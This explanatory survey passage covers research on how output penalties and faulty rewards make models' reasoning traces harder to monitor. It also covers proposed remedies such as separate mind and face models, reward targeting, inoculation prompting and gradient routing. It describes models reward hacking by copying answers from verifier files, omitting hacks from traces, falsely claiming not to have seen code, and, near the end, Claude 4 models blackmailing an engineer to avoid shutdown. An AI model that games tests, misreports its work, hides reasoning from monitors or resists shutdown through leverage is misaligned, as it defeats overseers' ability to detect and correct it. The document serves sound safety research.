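Suppose a model cheats on every attempt at a coding task, and the tests always accept the result. A grader reads the short explanation that comes with the code and fails any attempt whose explanation admits to cheating. The model discusses the cheating candidly in half of its traces, and the other half are bland. After a candid trace, the model often repeats the admission in its explanation, so only 60% of these attempts pass, compared with 90% after a bland trace.

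If a pass scores 1 and a fail scores 0, then Q is 0.6 for the candid trace and 0.9 for the bland one. Let p be the probability of the bland trace and θ its log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which is roughly the quantity that a network's weights adjust. The average reward is 0.6 + 0.3p, and p changes with θ at the rate p(1 − p). The gradient on the log-odds is therefore

dJ/dθ = p(1 − p) × (0.9 − 0.6)

which is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.075 at the start. It is positive, so training makes bland traces more common. With a step size of 1, they exceed 90% of all traces after about 44 updates and 99% after about 360. The share of attempts that pass the grader rises from 75% to almost 90%, which a developer could easily mistake for progress, but the model cheats as often as before.

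Drori and colleagues call this conditional spillover, because the model chooses each later token conditional on the earlier ones. Its strength depends on the gap in Q, which can also reverse sign. If the cheat were so difficult that the model usually failed without writing out a plan, candid traces might earn the higher average reward despite the penalty, and training would favour them. The argument from necessity then becomes a comparison between how much reward the trace gains by helping with the task and how much it loses to penalties.

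### Habits that carry over through shared weights

The output term of the update can change the trace too, because the same weights write both. For a small step of size η, it changes the log-probability of a trace z′ by approximately

η × R(y) × ( ∇ log π(z′ | x) · ∇ log π(y | x, z) )

The dot product measures how much the two gradients point in the same direction. Suppose a below-average score makes a word less probable in the output. If the model uses much the same weights to produce that word in its trace, the dot product is positive and the word becomes less probable there too. Drori and colleagues call this parametric spillover. More generally, a model that learns to make its outputs look safe may learn to do the same with everything it writes, including its trace.

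The size of this effect should depend on how differently a model treats its reasoning and its output. A commenter on the research note with the team's early results, *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* (2025), expected less spillover in models that distinguish more strongly between the two. A small model might treat everything it writes as one long response. Greenblatt uses a similar argument for his guess about Claude models, which sometimes think in the output.

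Conditional and parametric spillover can act at the same time and produce the same visible result. One of the researchers later disliked the names because they sound like two different effects rather than two proposed causes of one effect.

### The first experiments

In the research note, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on puzzles. In one puzzle, the model reads which objects set off a detector and works out whether a new object would too. It then gives its answer with a brief explanation. The researchers subtracted points whenever the explanation contained the word "detector", and in some runs the word disappeared from the reasoning trace too.

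Training may have just made one word less likely everywhere, and the researchers agreed with commenters that this was a strong reason to be sceptical of the single-word experiments taken alone. Their other environment allowed a better test. The model had to find the size of the largest island in a grid of ones and zeros, then submit its answer by running a program called `verifier.py`. The researchers had added a random number to the stored answer, so honest work always failed. To succeed, the model had to open the program and copy the answer from a variable named `GROUND_TRUTH`, or change the program to accept any answer.

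Penalising the phrase "ground truth" in the output almost eliminated it from the trace, where the model typically wrote "answer" instead. The model solved as many tasks as before. A competent monitor might well see through this change of vocabulary.

In a separate experiment, GPT-4.1-mini judged whether the model was talking about reading the verifier's code. The judge's input included only the explanation attached to each command, not the command or the trace. Early in training, the model openly discussed the value in the file in its traces. Later, it worked through the grid from scratch in the trace and never mentioned the file, even though it had read the answer there. In most attempts, the model also wrote in the explanation that it couldn't see the code, sometimes in the same turn as the command that opened it.

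The penalised models solved 82.6% of the tasks, compared with 93.8% for models trained without the penalty. A commenter suggested that rewards that produce obfuscation might be uncompetitive, or that the penalty might have removed some of the bad behaviour. The researchers replied that short training could explain the difference. In a single run four times as long, the model solved 87% of the tasks, and its trace mentioned the verifier even less. The researchers also had not searched hard for a setting that produced spillover. The two penalised phrases were the first they tried, although they needed several attempts to write a judge prompt that gave sensible penalties.

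### Three environments and their detection rates

The later paper uses larger models in two of its three environments and repeats each experiment ten times. The training reward is a reward for solving the task plus a penalty for some property of the output. To measure spillover, Drori and colleagues apply the penalty's check to the trace and record how often it detects the property, without using the result in training.

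In the first environment, a version of the terminal task, Qwen3-8B again has to read the answer from the checking program. Here the penalty applies either to the word "verifier" or to explanations that a judge model flags as references to reading the code.

In the second, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model factors the derivative of a polynomial. It can multiply the derivative out and then factor the result, or use the product rule and avoid the expanded form. The prompt contains worked examples of the product rule, but the model uses the rule only after training. The penalty applies to outputs that contain the expanded derivative.

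The third gives Qwen3-4B a question with a hint, such as a professor's opinion about the answer. The researchers chose the "correct" answer at random, so only the hint reveals it. A judge penalises outputs that mention the hint.

| Task and output penalty | Detected in trace, penalty alone | Detected in trace, penalty with both remedies | Training reward with both remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal, word "verifier" | about 0% | about 85% | about 1.0 |
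| Terminal, judge | 6% | 21% | about 0.53 |
| Polynomials, expanded derivative | near 0% | about 26% | about 1.0 |
| Questions with hints, judge | much lower than without the penalty | similar to training without the penalty | near 0 |

The remedies in the table are to use separate models for the trace and the output, and to change the trace's share of the reward. Without them, all four penalties sharply reduced detection in the trace. The drop is less dramatic in the judged terminal task because the judge was already missing most cases. It found the behaviour in only 17% of traces with no penalty, and the penalty cut its detections by about two-thirds.

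A reader objected that the polynomial result doesn't show obfuscation. The behaviour under study in that task is writing out the expanded derivative, so if the derivative appears in neither the trace nor the output, the model has stopped doing it and a monitor has nothing to detect. The researchers agreed, and they describe the result as an output penalty causing a large change in how the model reasons. They clarified this when revising the paper for the ICLR conference, though they conceded that the word "obfuscate" in the title could still mislead people. The evidence for obfuscation therefore comes from the terminal and hint tasks, where the model could not have found the answer without doing what the trace left out.

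### Separate models for thinking and answering

Drori and colleagues tested one remedy for each cause. For spillover through shared weights, they used a proposal by the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, who first called it "Shoggoth and Face" and now accepts the plainer name "mind and face". It works as follows:

1. The mind, a model with weights θ, reads the task and writes the trace.
2. The face, a model with separate weights φ, reads the task and the trace and writes the output.
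3. The grader scores the output alone.
4. The training algorithm updates θ along R(y) × ∇ log π_θ(z | x), and φ along R(y) × ∇ log π_φ(y | x, z).

A habit that the face learns, such as never admitting to a cheat, is stored in φ and can't carry over to the trace. But the mind's update still contains the full reward, so if the face passes the grader more often after a bland trace, training will still favour bland traces, as in the numerical example. In the first experiments, the method preserved the word "detector" in some runs but not in others, which the researchers took as some evidence of conditional spillover.

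Running two models also takes more memory and computation, because both sets of weights must stay loaded and the face has to process the whole trace before it can start to write. The researchers put the upper limit at twice the computation of a single model. In their judged terminal experiment, unoptimised training took 30% longer, and a smaller face might reduce this. A commenter on the research note suggested that companies that show users a summary of the trace may already be sending it to a second model, which could write the user's answer as well.

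### Removing the penalty from the trace's reward

The other remedy, reward targeting, addresses conditional spillover. It requires a reward with two separate parts, R_task for solving the task and R_pen for the output penalty. The ordinary update is

(R_task + R_pen) × ( ∇ log π(z | x) + ∇ log π(y | x, z) )

Multiplying this out gives four products. Reward targeting deletes the one in which the output penalty multiplies the trace's gradient, leaving

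R_task × ∇ log π(z | x) + (R_task + R_pen) × ∇ log π(y | x, z)

In the numerical example, every attempt solves the task and earns an R_task of 1, so the gap between 0.6 and 0.9 comes entirely from the penalty. With reward targeting, candid and bland traces both receive a reward of 1, so the gradient on the log-odds is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0 = 0 and the mix of traces does not change. Training still changes the output to avoid the penalty. If one model writes both parts, this can also change the trace through the shared weights, which is why the researchers combined the two remedies.

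The combination recovered all or most of the lost detections in the terminal and polynomial tasks without reducing the reward. In the hint task, it kept the traces about as informative as they were without a penalty, but the training reward fell almost to zero. Each remedy on its own preserved more of the reward but gave weaker protection. The hint task is therefore an exception to the abstract's claim that the remedies improve on ordinary training in both monitorability and task performance. This loss of reward may be avoidable, since a face model could in principle learn to take the answer from the trace and leave the hint out of its explanation.

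Reward targeting also requires the developer to separate the penalty from the task reward. This is easy when the penalty comes from a separate check, but a preference model mixes usefulness, tone and apparent honesty into a single score, so there is no penalty term to remove. Even when the two can be separated, R_task still shapes the trace, and training will make candid traces rarer if they happen to solve fewer tasks.

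*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) also changes the update and leaves the reward alone, but it addresses a different fault, in which the answer draws directly on the prompt and bypasses the trace. One method blocks answer tokens from attending to the prompt while the algorithm computes the update, so the answer has to rely on the trace. In another, only the trace positions contribute to the weight update. These methods made shortcuts and reward hacking more visible in the traces of models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The experiments had no penalty on admissions in the output, so they don't show whether the methods would prevent feedback spillover. Concentrating the update on the trace could conceivably make conditional spillover worse.

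### Obfuscation on tasks the model never trained on

Baker and colleagues left open whether obfuscation learned on one kind of task appears on others. Mitrani, Bhanji and colleagues (2026) found in *Learned Chain-of-Thought Obfuscation Generalises to Unseen Tasks* that it can, including when only the output is supervised.

They trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice questions that came with leaked information. The system prompt told the model to ignore the leak, but the reward went to the answer that the leak favoured. There were four kinds of question:

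- A general-knowledge question came with a grader's scores, which pointed to a wrong answer.
- A user stated a belief before asking a factual question, and agreeing with the user earned the reward.
- The model chose between two functions after seeing a narrow set of tests that the incorrect one passed.
- One option benefited the user but was morally corrupt.

In some training runs, a second model penalised any mention of the hack in the trace, and in others it penalised only mentions in the summary that followed. Each run used three of the four kinds of question, plus 800 ordinary questions to keep the trained model's behaviour stable. The researchers then tested it on the fourth kind, and on a new set of questions in which a user holds a false and dangerous medical belief.

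When the penalty applied to the trace, the models hacked nearly all the training tasks and the monitor flagged almost nothing, much as in OpenAI's experiment. The same pattern appeared on unseen tasks. When the penalty applied only to the summary, the models again hacked unseen tasks and left the hack out of their traces. In a medical example, a user believed in treating a burn with essential oils. The model expressed confusion about basic first aid in its trace, then chose the essential oils over the correct treatment.

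Some obfuscated traces expressed great uncertainty and then appeared to guess. Others discussed something irrelevant, such as the grammar of the question. The third kind looked like ordinary reasoning about the question but ended, without explanation, at the answer the leak indicated. This kind gives a monitor the least evidence, especially if nobody knows the correct answer.

During training, the leaked information appeared between special tags, so the models might have learned a narrow rule about tagged text. To check this, Mitrani and colleagues rewrote the unseen questions with the leak in ordinary prose. They tested models trained with the penalty on the trace, and obfuscation still carried over, but less strongly. In the 8-billion-parameter model, it carried over to choosing code and exploiting leaked scores but not to agreeing with a user's belief, and results varied for choosing the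 morally corrupt option.

These experiments show that the carry-over can happen, but they provide little evidence about how often it does. The published curves are the clearest examples from four training runs. The researchers also penalized summaries more strictly than traces, to imitate the strong pressure that ordinary training puts on final answers.

### Traces that stay on the official task

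All the penalties described so far punished the model for mentioning something. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, used no such penalty and found that traces can still become harder to monitor when the output reward is wrong. They trained two copies each of three open models: gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model. One copy earned a reward that matched the instructions, and the other earned a reward that contradicted them.

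The experiment used three tasks. In the first, the prompt set a word limit and the faulty reward went only to answers that exceeded it. In the second, the model compared responses that people had rated as equally good, and the faulty reward favoured whichever one came from Google's Gemini. In the third, the model wrote programs, and the faulty reward went only to those that passed at least one test and failed at least one. On average, the copies with the faulty reward hacked in 87% of attempts, compared with 5% for the others. A monitor that read the task and the trace flagged only 18% of the hacks.

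In the word-limit task, the traces were mainly about staying within the limit, but the answers could be up to three times that long. A preference for Gemini rarely appeared in the comparison traces. In some of the coding runs, the reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code", so the monitor had nothing to assess.

The trace term of the update may explain why the reasoning stayed on the official task. If the model learns to write long answers whatever its trace contains, Q(z) is the same for every trace. The probabilities of all traces add up to one, so the average of ∇ log π(z | x) is zero, and with Q(z) constant, the trace term is zero too. Training then no longer pushes the trace in any direction, and the trace keeps paraphrasing the prompt while the output term changes the answers.

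Other evidence suggests that models often learn this way. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 40 puzzle tasks using only outcome rewards. On 19 of the tasks, the model's answers came to depend less on its reasoning.

Prompts rarely contradict the reward outright, so Yan and Hewitt also removed the word limit from the prompt while still rewarding long answers. The monitor's average score stayed low, but its score improved for gpt-oss-120b, whose traces listed many topics to cover and so made a long answer predictable.

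### How far the results reach

The experiments with output penalties all used Qwen models of 4 to 14 billion parameters. Larger models may separate reasoning from answering more, which would weaken spillover through shared weights. Size alone would not remove conditional spillover, because a model of any size conditions its output on its trace. Yan and Hewitt's results extend to a 120-billion-parameter model, but they concern faulty rewards with no penalty on disclosure.

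The tasks are also artificial in a way that favours obfuscation. A commenter on the research note pointed out that the model could earn the task reward only by cheating, and that the judge never saw the command it used to cheat. The penalty could therefore discourage the model from mentioning the cheat, but it could not directly discourage the cheating, as it might have if the judge had seen the command. Real graders can be in a similar position when they read a model's closing message to the user and cannot easily check what it did. If training then penalises any admission of a shortcut, the model can avoid the penalty either by not taking the shortcut or by not admitting to it.

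The models also didn't need to write down the behaviour that disappeared from their traces, since opening a file or following a hint takes almost no thought. Bürger and colleagues identify only two earlier studies that demonstrably made the trace necessary, and in both, monitors caught all or nearly all of the behaviour they were meant to detect. Drori and colleagues say their results do not contradict this. Their models left out steps they did not need to write, or gave a plainly false account of their method.

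A harder test would penalise content that is part of solving the problem. One reader of the research note suggested a puzzle with detectors for warm colours, soft objects and round objects, plus a final detector that depends on a combination of the others. A small model probably couldn't solve this without writing about detectors. If an output penalty still removed mentions of detectors from the trace, the model would have to be using some substitute for those words.

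Another commenter described a precedent for such substitutes, which came from training a model on stories about what different characters know, with a penalty on a small set of names. The model replaced the names with nicknames or filler tokens, did the same for names that had not appeared in training, and sometimes relied on the replacements to reach its answer. The commenter doubted that a penalty on the output alone would do this, because the model can finish its reasoning and then leave the names out of its answer.

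## Preventing misbehaviour through tasks, prompts and selective updates

A penalty on the trace or the output can teach a model to stop mentioning things it still does. Developers who want less reward hacking can instead repair the task so that the hack earns no reward, reword the prompt during training, train without the attempts that a monitor flags, or let those attempts change only parameters that the developers later remove.

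Suppose a model earns full reward on 100 attempts at coding tasks, 60 with honest solutions and 40 with hacks. In 30 of the hacks, the model openly describes the trick in its reasoning trace, and the monitor flags only those 30.

| Method | 60 honest solutions | 30 described hacks | 10 undescribed hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the task | Earn the reward | Fail | Fail |
| Reword the prompt | Train the model under a prompt that requests hacking | Same | Same |
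| Leave out flagged attempts | Train the model | No effect | Train the model |
| Confine flagged updates | Change all trainable parameters | Change only removable parameters | Change all trainable parameters |

Repairing a task or rewording a prompt affects a hack in the same way whether or not the trace describes it. Leaving attempts out of training, or confining their updates, depends on the monitor's verdict, so if the monitor reads the trace, what the model learns depends on the trace too.

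### Repairing the task

A repair usually starts when the monitor flags an attempted hack. An engineer then finds and corrects the fault that let the hack earn reward. When OpenAI staff noticed the `exit(0)` and `SkipTest` hacks, for example, they patched the bugs responsible for each, and the hacking rate then fell sharply.

In the example, closing the exploit makes all 40 hacks fail, including the 10 that the monitor missed. A model can avoid a penalty on its trace by leaving out a sentence, but it can't make a closed exploit work again by rewording the trace. A trace that states the hack openly now earns the same score as a bland trace that leads to the same hack, so training doesn't favour the bland one.

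In the arithmetic game Countdown-Code, the model receives a few integers and a target, and must write an expression that uses each integer once and equals the target. It returns two files, a solution and a test, and earns full reward if its solution passes its own test. It can cheat by rewriting the test or by swapping in an easier problem. In one experiment in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) repaired half of the prompts. For these, they scored the solution against the original numbers and target, ignored any change to the test file, and said so in the prompt.

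All the training methods they compared then produced about the same skill at the real game, because even a model that always hacked the faulty half of the tasks could practise on the other half. A partial repair can therefore preserve a model's abilities without making it honest. It might also teach the model to recognise which tasks have faults, since the prompt revealed this here.

A developer could instead train only on different tasks that have no known exploits, but those tasks may teach the wrong skill. When Ward and colleagues trained a model only on LeetCode programming problems with sound tests, it learned no hacks but improved only slightly at Countdown.

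Fixing faults in training tasks works best where a program can check the model's work. A developer can make a test file read-only, but no equivalent safeguard exists for a business report or a conversation, and the grader is often a person or a model with imperfect judgement. Someone also has to find each fault, and a monitor that reads the reasoning trace will tend to miss faults that the model exploits without mentioning them.

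OpenAI published a hacking rate but did not publish a comparison of monitorability before and after the patches. Yan and Hewitt's results with faulty rewards give some reason to expect that such patches make traces easier to monitor.

Developers also have to decide what to do when a monitor finds something after training. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (late October 2026) describes a layered system for monitoring the company's internal traffic. The lowest layer is a set of probes on the network's internal activations, followed by a reviewer model, an investigating agent and a further stage of automated investigation. People then respond, ideally before an incident escalates. OpenAI treats monitoring agents "without incentivizing obfuscation or evasion" as a separate topic from how well the system detects misbehaviour.

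Reasoning traces are easiest to keep free of training pressure when staff respond to an alert by changing the agent's circumstances rather than its weights. For example, they can stop a run or withdraw a permission. The pressure returns if developers later penalise a model in training for flagged transcripts, or remove those transcripts from the next model's training data.

### Asking for the misbehaviour during training

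Sometimes a developer knows roughly what is wrong with the reward or the data but can't fix it. Inoculation prompting, which two teams introduced in October 2025, changes the instructions to match the faulty training signal. The developer adds a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, trains on the same responses, and removes the request at deployment.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Inoculation Prompting* on programs that pass one visible test by hard-coding its answer. They added instructions such as "Your code should only work on the provided test case" to the training prompts and fine-tuned Qwen-2-7B, a small open model, entirely on such programs. They then removed the instructions and checked the model's new programs against the visible test and two hidden ones.

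The inoculated models wrote more correct programs and hacked less than models trained on the same data without the instructions. With two of the four instructions, they did better than the model had before training. The hacks were still valid Python written in response to a request, so the model could learn to produce that from them. Four unrelated instructions worked much worse, so a difference between training and test prompts isn't enough to explain the result.

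In *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper with the same short title, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) suggest that the added instruction makes the unwanted behaviour less surprising to the model, which leaves less for training to change. Suppose the model hard-codes answers in 2% of attempts under an ordinary prompt and in 90% when the prompt asks for it, and that fine-tuning raises the rate to 99% under the training prompt. Without inoculation, training multiplies the odds of hard-coding by about 4,850, from 1:49 to 99:1. With inoculation, it multiplies them by 11, from 9:1 to 99:1. If all of that smaller change carried over to the ordinary prompt, the odds there would become 11:49, a hard-coding rate of about 18% instead of 99%.

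On this account, a good inoculation prompt already produces the behaviour before training. Wichers and colleagues found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 between how strongly a prompt elicited the behaviour and how well it inoculated against it. This test was not useful for Qwen-2-7B, because the untuned model did not follow the instructions. Small differences in wording can also matter. In an experiment on sycophancy, Gemma 2B learned to agree with users' solutions to maths problems. An instruction to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct reduced this habit, but one to "respond as if" it was correct was much less effective.

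The method can separate two traits that always occur together in the training data. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers that were all in capitalised Spanish, with the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish." When tested without that prompt, the model almost never answered in Spanish but still often used capitals.

They also applied it to emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, makes a model express malicious views in unrelated conversations. Adding the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training data greatly reduced this wider effect in all three of their settings, one of which used examples of reward hacking. However, the models kept the narrow habits they had learned, even without the sentence in the prompt, so a prompt about malice may keep a reward-hacking model from becoming hostile in general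 without necessarily stopping the hacking.

Ward and colleagues cite a 2025 Anthropic study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* by MacDiarmid and colleagues, as evidence that reward hacking in reinforcement learning could also generalise more widely, to deception and sabotage of research. An inoculation prompt from that study tells the model that hacking will help the developers find weaknesses in their environments and that it counts as "helpful, aligned behavior in this case".

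In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts, so a prompt that asks for hacks will also tend to produce more of them. Recontextualisation avoids this by inoculating only when the algorithm updates the weights. Let x be the ordinary prompt and x′ the version that requests the hack. The model writes its trace z and output y in response to x, but the update follows

R(y) × ∇ log π(z, y | x′)

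as though the model had been responding to x′. A hack that occurs anyway becomes more probable mainly under a prompt that asks for it. Wichers and colleagues had proposed the same procedure as a way to extend their method to reinforcement learning. It has a possible drawback, which is that the algorithm trains on text the model might never have written in response to x′.

Ward and colleagues tested ordinary inoculation in Countdown-Code, with the request present while the model wrote its attempts. They tried several prompts, including one that told the model to rewrite the test so that it always passed. When every task had faults, the best prompt reduced but did not eliminate the hacking that the model learned. When half of the tasks were sound, inoculation worked as well as Ward and colleagues' own, more elaborate method.

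Inoculated models can also misbehave again when a prompt resembles the training context. Tan and colleagues found that the system prompt "You write insecure code" could still bring out broad misalignment, although it does not ask for malice and did not appear in training. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) extends this finding, reporting misaligned behaviour from inoculated GPT-4.1 models under several system prompts, one of them benign. A developer who tests only with the ordinary prompt could therefore overestimate how well inoculation has worked.

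These experiments measured behaviour, not monitorability, and the fine-tuned models in the two 2025 papers answer without a separate reasoning trace. In principle, inoculation should do little harm to monitorability, because a model with permission to hack loses no reward by describing the hack. Inoculation also removes the conflict between instructions and reward during training, which made traces uninformative in Yan and Hewitt's experiments. But any hacking that remains after training will occur under prompts that don't request it, and it is unclear how openly the model would then describe it in its traces.

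### Leaving out the attempts that a monitor flags

Discarding flagged attempts never takes points from the model for what it writes, so it seems gentler than a penalty. In the example, dropping the 30 flagged hacks leaves 60 honest solutions and 10 hacks. Hacks fall from 40% of the data to about 14%, but the traces describe none of the remaining hacks.

Suppose the developer fine-tunes the model until its attempts match the proportions in the filtered data. Hacks that the model describes in its reasoning disappear, but hacks that it doesn't describe rise from 10% of attempts to 14%. A second round of filtering has no effect, because the monitor wouldn't flag any of the remaining hacks.

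The filter gives each attempt the training weight

R(y) × (1 − M(z))

where M(z) is 1 if the monitor flags the trace and 0 if it doesn't. Replacing one trace with another can change this weight even if the output stays the same. The procedure therefore selects on the trace, although the reward R is trace-blind. In reinforcement learning, a discarded attempt has no effect on the weights, while a penalty makes the attempt's tokens less probable. Filtering thus applies weaker pressure than a penalty, but in the same direction.

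Ward and colleagues compared filtering with penalties in six very simple environments, using SmolLM2-135M, a tiny language model. In one environment, the model answered questions such as what colour a banana is, and earned a bonus for padding the answer with certain words. The monitor recognised only some of the padding. Across the six environments, models trained with either method kept hacking, almost always in ways the monitor missed. The monitors checked only the answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether either method leads models to stop revealing their hacking in their reasoning traces.

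If a monitor misses hacks at random, the main problem is that filtering removes too few of them. In another experiment, Ward and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on records of AI agents doing coding tasks. Half of the records contained hacks, and the researchers labelled one hack in five. Removing the labelled records reduced the share of records with hacks only from 50% to about 44%. On new tasks, only the filtered model and the model trained on all the data with no intervention hacked more than about 5% of the time.

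Whether discarding an attempt harms traces depends on the reason for discarding it. If a hidden test identifies the hacks, all 40 in the example are discarded, whatever their traces contain. A monitor that reads only the actions also avoids selecting directly on the trace, although feedback spillover can still change the trace.

A developer who has only a trace monitor could discard every attempt at a task once the monitor flags one of them. Suppose the model has an independent 75% chance of describing each hack openly in its trace. If it hacks the same task four times, the chance that it describes none of the hacks is 0.25⁴, or about 0.4%, so this rule would remove nearly all the undescribed hacks on such tasks. The rule would discard honest attempts too, and it would fail if the model never described a particular kind of hack. But whether the model described a hack in any one trace would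 affect which attempts it learns from much less than if the developer discarded only the flagged attempts.

### Confining flagged updates to removable parameters

Gradient routing keeps the flagged attempts in training but limits which parameters they can change. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) introduced the technique, which masks the gradient according to the data so that certain examples update only a chosen region of the network. The developer can later delete that region. The paper's reinforcement learning test was small, with a 273,000-parameter model moving around a five-by-five grid.

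Ward and colleagues adapted the idea to language models in October 2026 and called their method GRAFT. They freeze the original model and add two small groups of neurons, called adapters, to each of its layers. The retain adapter should learn the wanted behaviour, and the forget adapter should learn the hacking. The feed-forward part of each layer then computes

MLP(x) + g_R(x) + g_F(x)

where x is its input, MLP is the original computation, and g_R and g_F are the contributions of the retain and forget adapters. In Qwen3-8B, the adapters together add only about 0.7% to the number of parameters. Training works as follows:

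1. The model attempts the tasks with both adapters switched on. The monitor's verdict doesn't affect the reward.
2. Attempts that the monitor doesn't flag update both adapters.
3. Flagged attempts update only the forget adapter, with twice the usual gradient.
4. The model also practises on separate "anchor" tasks with only the retain adapter switched on, so that it learns to work without the forget adapter.
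5. After training, the developer removes the forget adapter.

Doubling the gradient in the third step helps keep the monitor from acting as a reward. A flagged attempt updates only half of the trainable parameters, so without the doubling the model would learn flagged hacks more slowly than unflagged ones. Training would then favour the hacks that the monitor misses, much as a mild penalty for flagged hacks would.

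In Countdown-Code, the monitor flagged only hacks that replaced the test with one that always passes. Qwen3-8B hacked in 4.7% of attempts before reinforcement learning. After training with a penalty on flagged attempts, it never used this hack but used another in about 26% of attempts, and the monitor would have reported none of them. A developer who compared the alternatives to GRAFT using only the training reward and the monitor's flags would have chosen a penalised model that hacked in 28% of attempts.

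With GRAFT, the model replaced the test in up to 38% of attempts while both adapters were on. When the researchers removed the forget adapter, hacks of every kind fell to about 1.6%. The model also solved problems at a rate about 16 percentage points higher than before training on a version of the game that made hacking impossible.

Ward and colleagues then gave the Countdown-trained models two other sets of programming tasks with editable tests.

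| Training on Countdown-Code | Hacking on HumanEval | Hacking on LeetCode |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4% | 11.5% |
| No intervention | about 29% | about 63% |
| Penalty on flagged attempts | about 7% | about 39% |
| Inoculation prompting | about 6% | about 25% |
| GRAFT, forget adapter removed | 1.2% | 9.9% |

The LeetCode column overstates how well GRAFT works, because GRAFT's anchor tasks were LeetCode problems with sound tests. But the anchors can't explain the whole difference. When the researchers switched off the routing and let every attempt update both adapters, the model still hacked about 25% of the LeetCode tests after they removed the forget adapter.

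The retain adapter still learns from the hacks that the monitor misses. In the example, it learns from the 60 honest solutions and the 10 undescribed hacks, the same attempts that a filter would leave. Ward and colleagues offer three possible reasons why GRAFT still does better than filtering. First, a model that can already earn the reward with a flagged hack gains little from discovering others, and in Countdown the other kinds never spread. Second, the forget adapter may act like an inoculation prompt, making a missed hack less surprising and so reducing the update it causes. Third, a missed hack may strengthen features that the forget adapter already has, leaving the retain adapter mostly unchanged. They consider their evidence for the second and third explanations limited.

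If the first explanation is the main one, the method depends on the monitor recognising the hack that the model finds first. This can matter a great deal, judging by results in one of the toy environments, where the model did addition and earned a bonus for padding its answers. When the researchers swapped the forms of padding that the monitor could and couldn't recognise, the GRAFT-trained model hacked in about 60% of cases.

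GRAFT did better in the other toy environments, where it produced less hacking than any other method the researchers tried. It often reduced hacking substantially even when the monitor flagged only a tenth of the hacks it could recognise. However, a fifth of the attempts in these runs were anchor attempts, which carried a penalty for flagged hacks, so the monitor still partly affected the reward. Models trained with GRAFT also often did worse on the intended task than models trained with a penalty. In a harder version of a sorting task, the model tried the hack on every prompt, so it had no honest attempts to learn from. A penalty did slightly better there because it made honest sorting worthwhile.

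The largest GRAFT experiment used the coding records, with one hack in five labelled. The researchers tested the fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on 99 new tasks, using a prompt that told it to subvert the intended solution. The GRAFT model hacked none of the tasks. The original model hacked about 30%, as did a model trained on data from which the researchers had removed every hack. A model trained without routing hacked about 80%. Ward and colleagues note that developers may not want a model to ignore such an instruction, and they use the test only to show how strongly GRAFT can suppress a tendency. Under ordinary prompts, GRAFT's advantage was unclear because most of the methods, including inoculation with the Anthropic prompt, kept hacking below about 5%. The researchers also did only one training run for each method.

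GRAFT needs at least some labelled hacks. *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* describes an attempt to do without them by initialising one adapter with a bias towards hacking, so that it would absorb the hacking-related updates. This suppressed about 63% of the hacking, while earlier methods that used labelled examples had suppressed nearly all of it.

The GRAFT experiments measured hacking and task performance, but not monitorability. In the reinforcement-learning experiments, the monitors were simple rules with deliberate blind spots, and Qwen3-32B ran with its reasoning mode switched off. A developer using GRAFT on a frontier model would probably want a monitor that reads the trace, because it would catch more hacks. The forget adapter would then learn mainly from hacks that the trace describes, and might learn to describe hacks as well as to commit them. Removing the adapter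 could remove both behaviours, so any remaining hacks might be harder to detect from the trace, even if there were far fewer of them.

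## Supervised training on documents, answers and written reasoning

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate text that the developer has chosen, so the model has no faulty test to exploit. This training avoids the conflict between reward and penalty that led to obfuscation in OpenAI's experiment, but it can still change the reasoning trace.

For a training text with tokens w₁ to wₙ, supervised fine-tuning adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

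L = − Σ mₜ log π(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

where mₜ is 1 for a token that the model should learn to write and 0 for a token that only provides context. For an ordinary document, every token counts and none belongs to a trace. For a demonstration, meaning an example of a good reply to some request, the developer can count only the answer or count the written reasoning too.

### Documents about how an AI should behave

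Anthropic trains Claude partly on documents that other models have written about how Claude should behave. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe the process in *Teaching Claude Why*. A model invents about a hundred types of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, divides them into several thousand subtypes, and writes and revises documents of each. Most are about Claude's constitution, and others are stories about AIs that behave well. The constitution is Anthropic's detailed description of the values and behaviour it wants the model to have, and Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) published a version of it as *Claude's Constitution*. The developers train a base model (one that has only learned to continue text) on these documents, then fine-tune it on ordinary conversations.

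Kutasov and colleagues wanted to stop misbehaviour such as blackmail. In one of their tests, the model is handling a company's email when it learns that an employee called Kyle is about to shut it down and finds evidence that he is having an affair. Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed him. The researchers blame a gap in the safety training, which consisted mostly of conversations in which the model had no tools. Faced with an unfamiliar situation, the model seems to have treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs often do in fiction. As evidence, the researchers report that the AI in a related sabotage test misbehaved much more often when it had a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude.

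Documents can change what the model expects of AIs in general. Training on a large collection of documents about the constitution, with an emphasis on positive stories, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. In a separate comparison, adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Many of these stories were about ordinary difficult conversations and described the AI's thoughts as it set boundaries or stayed calm. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether this psychological content matters or whether any stories about kind AIs would be enough.

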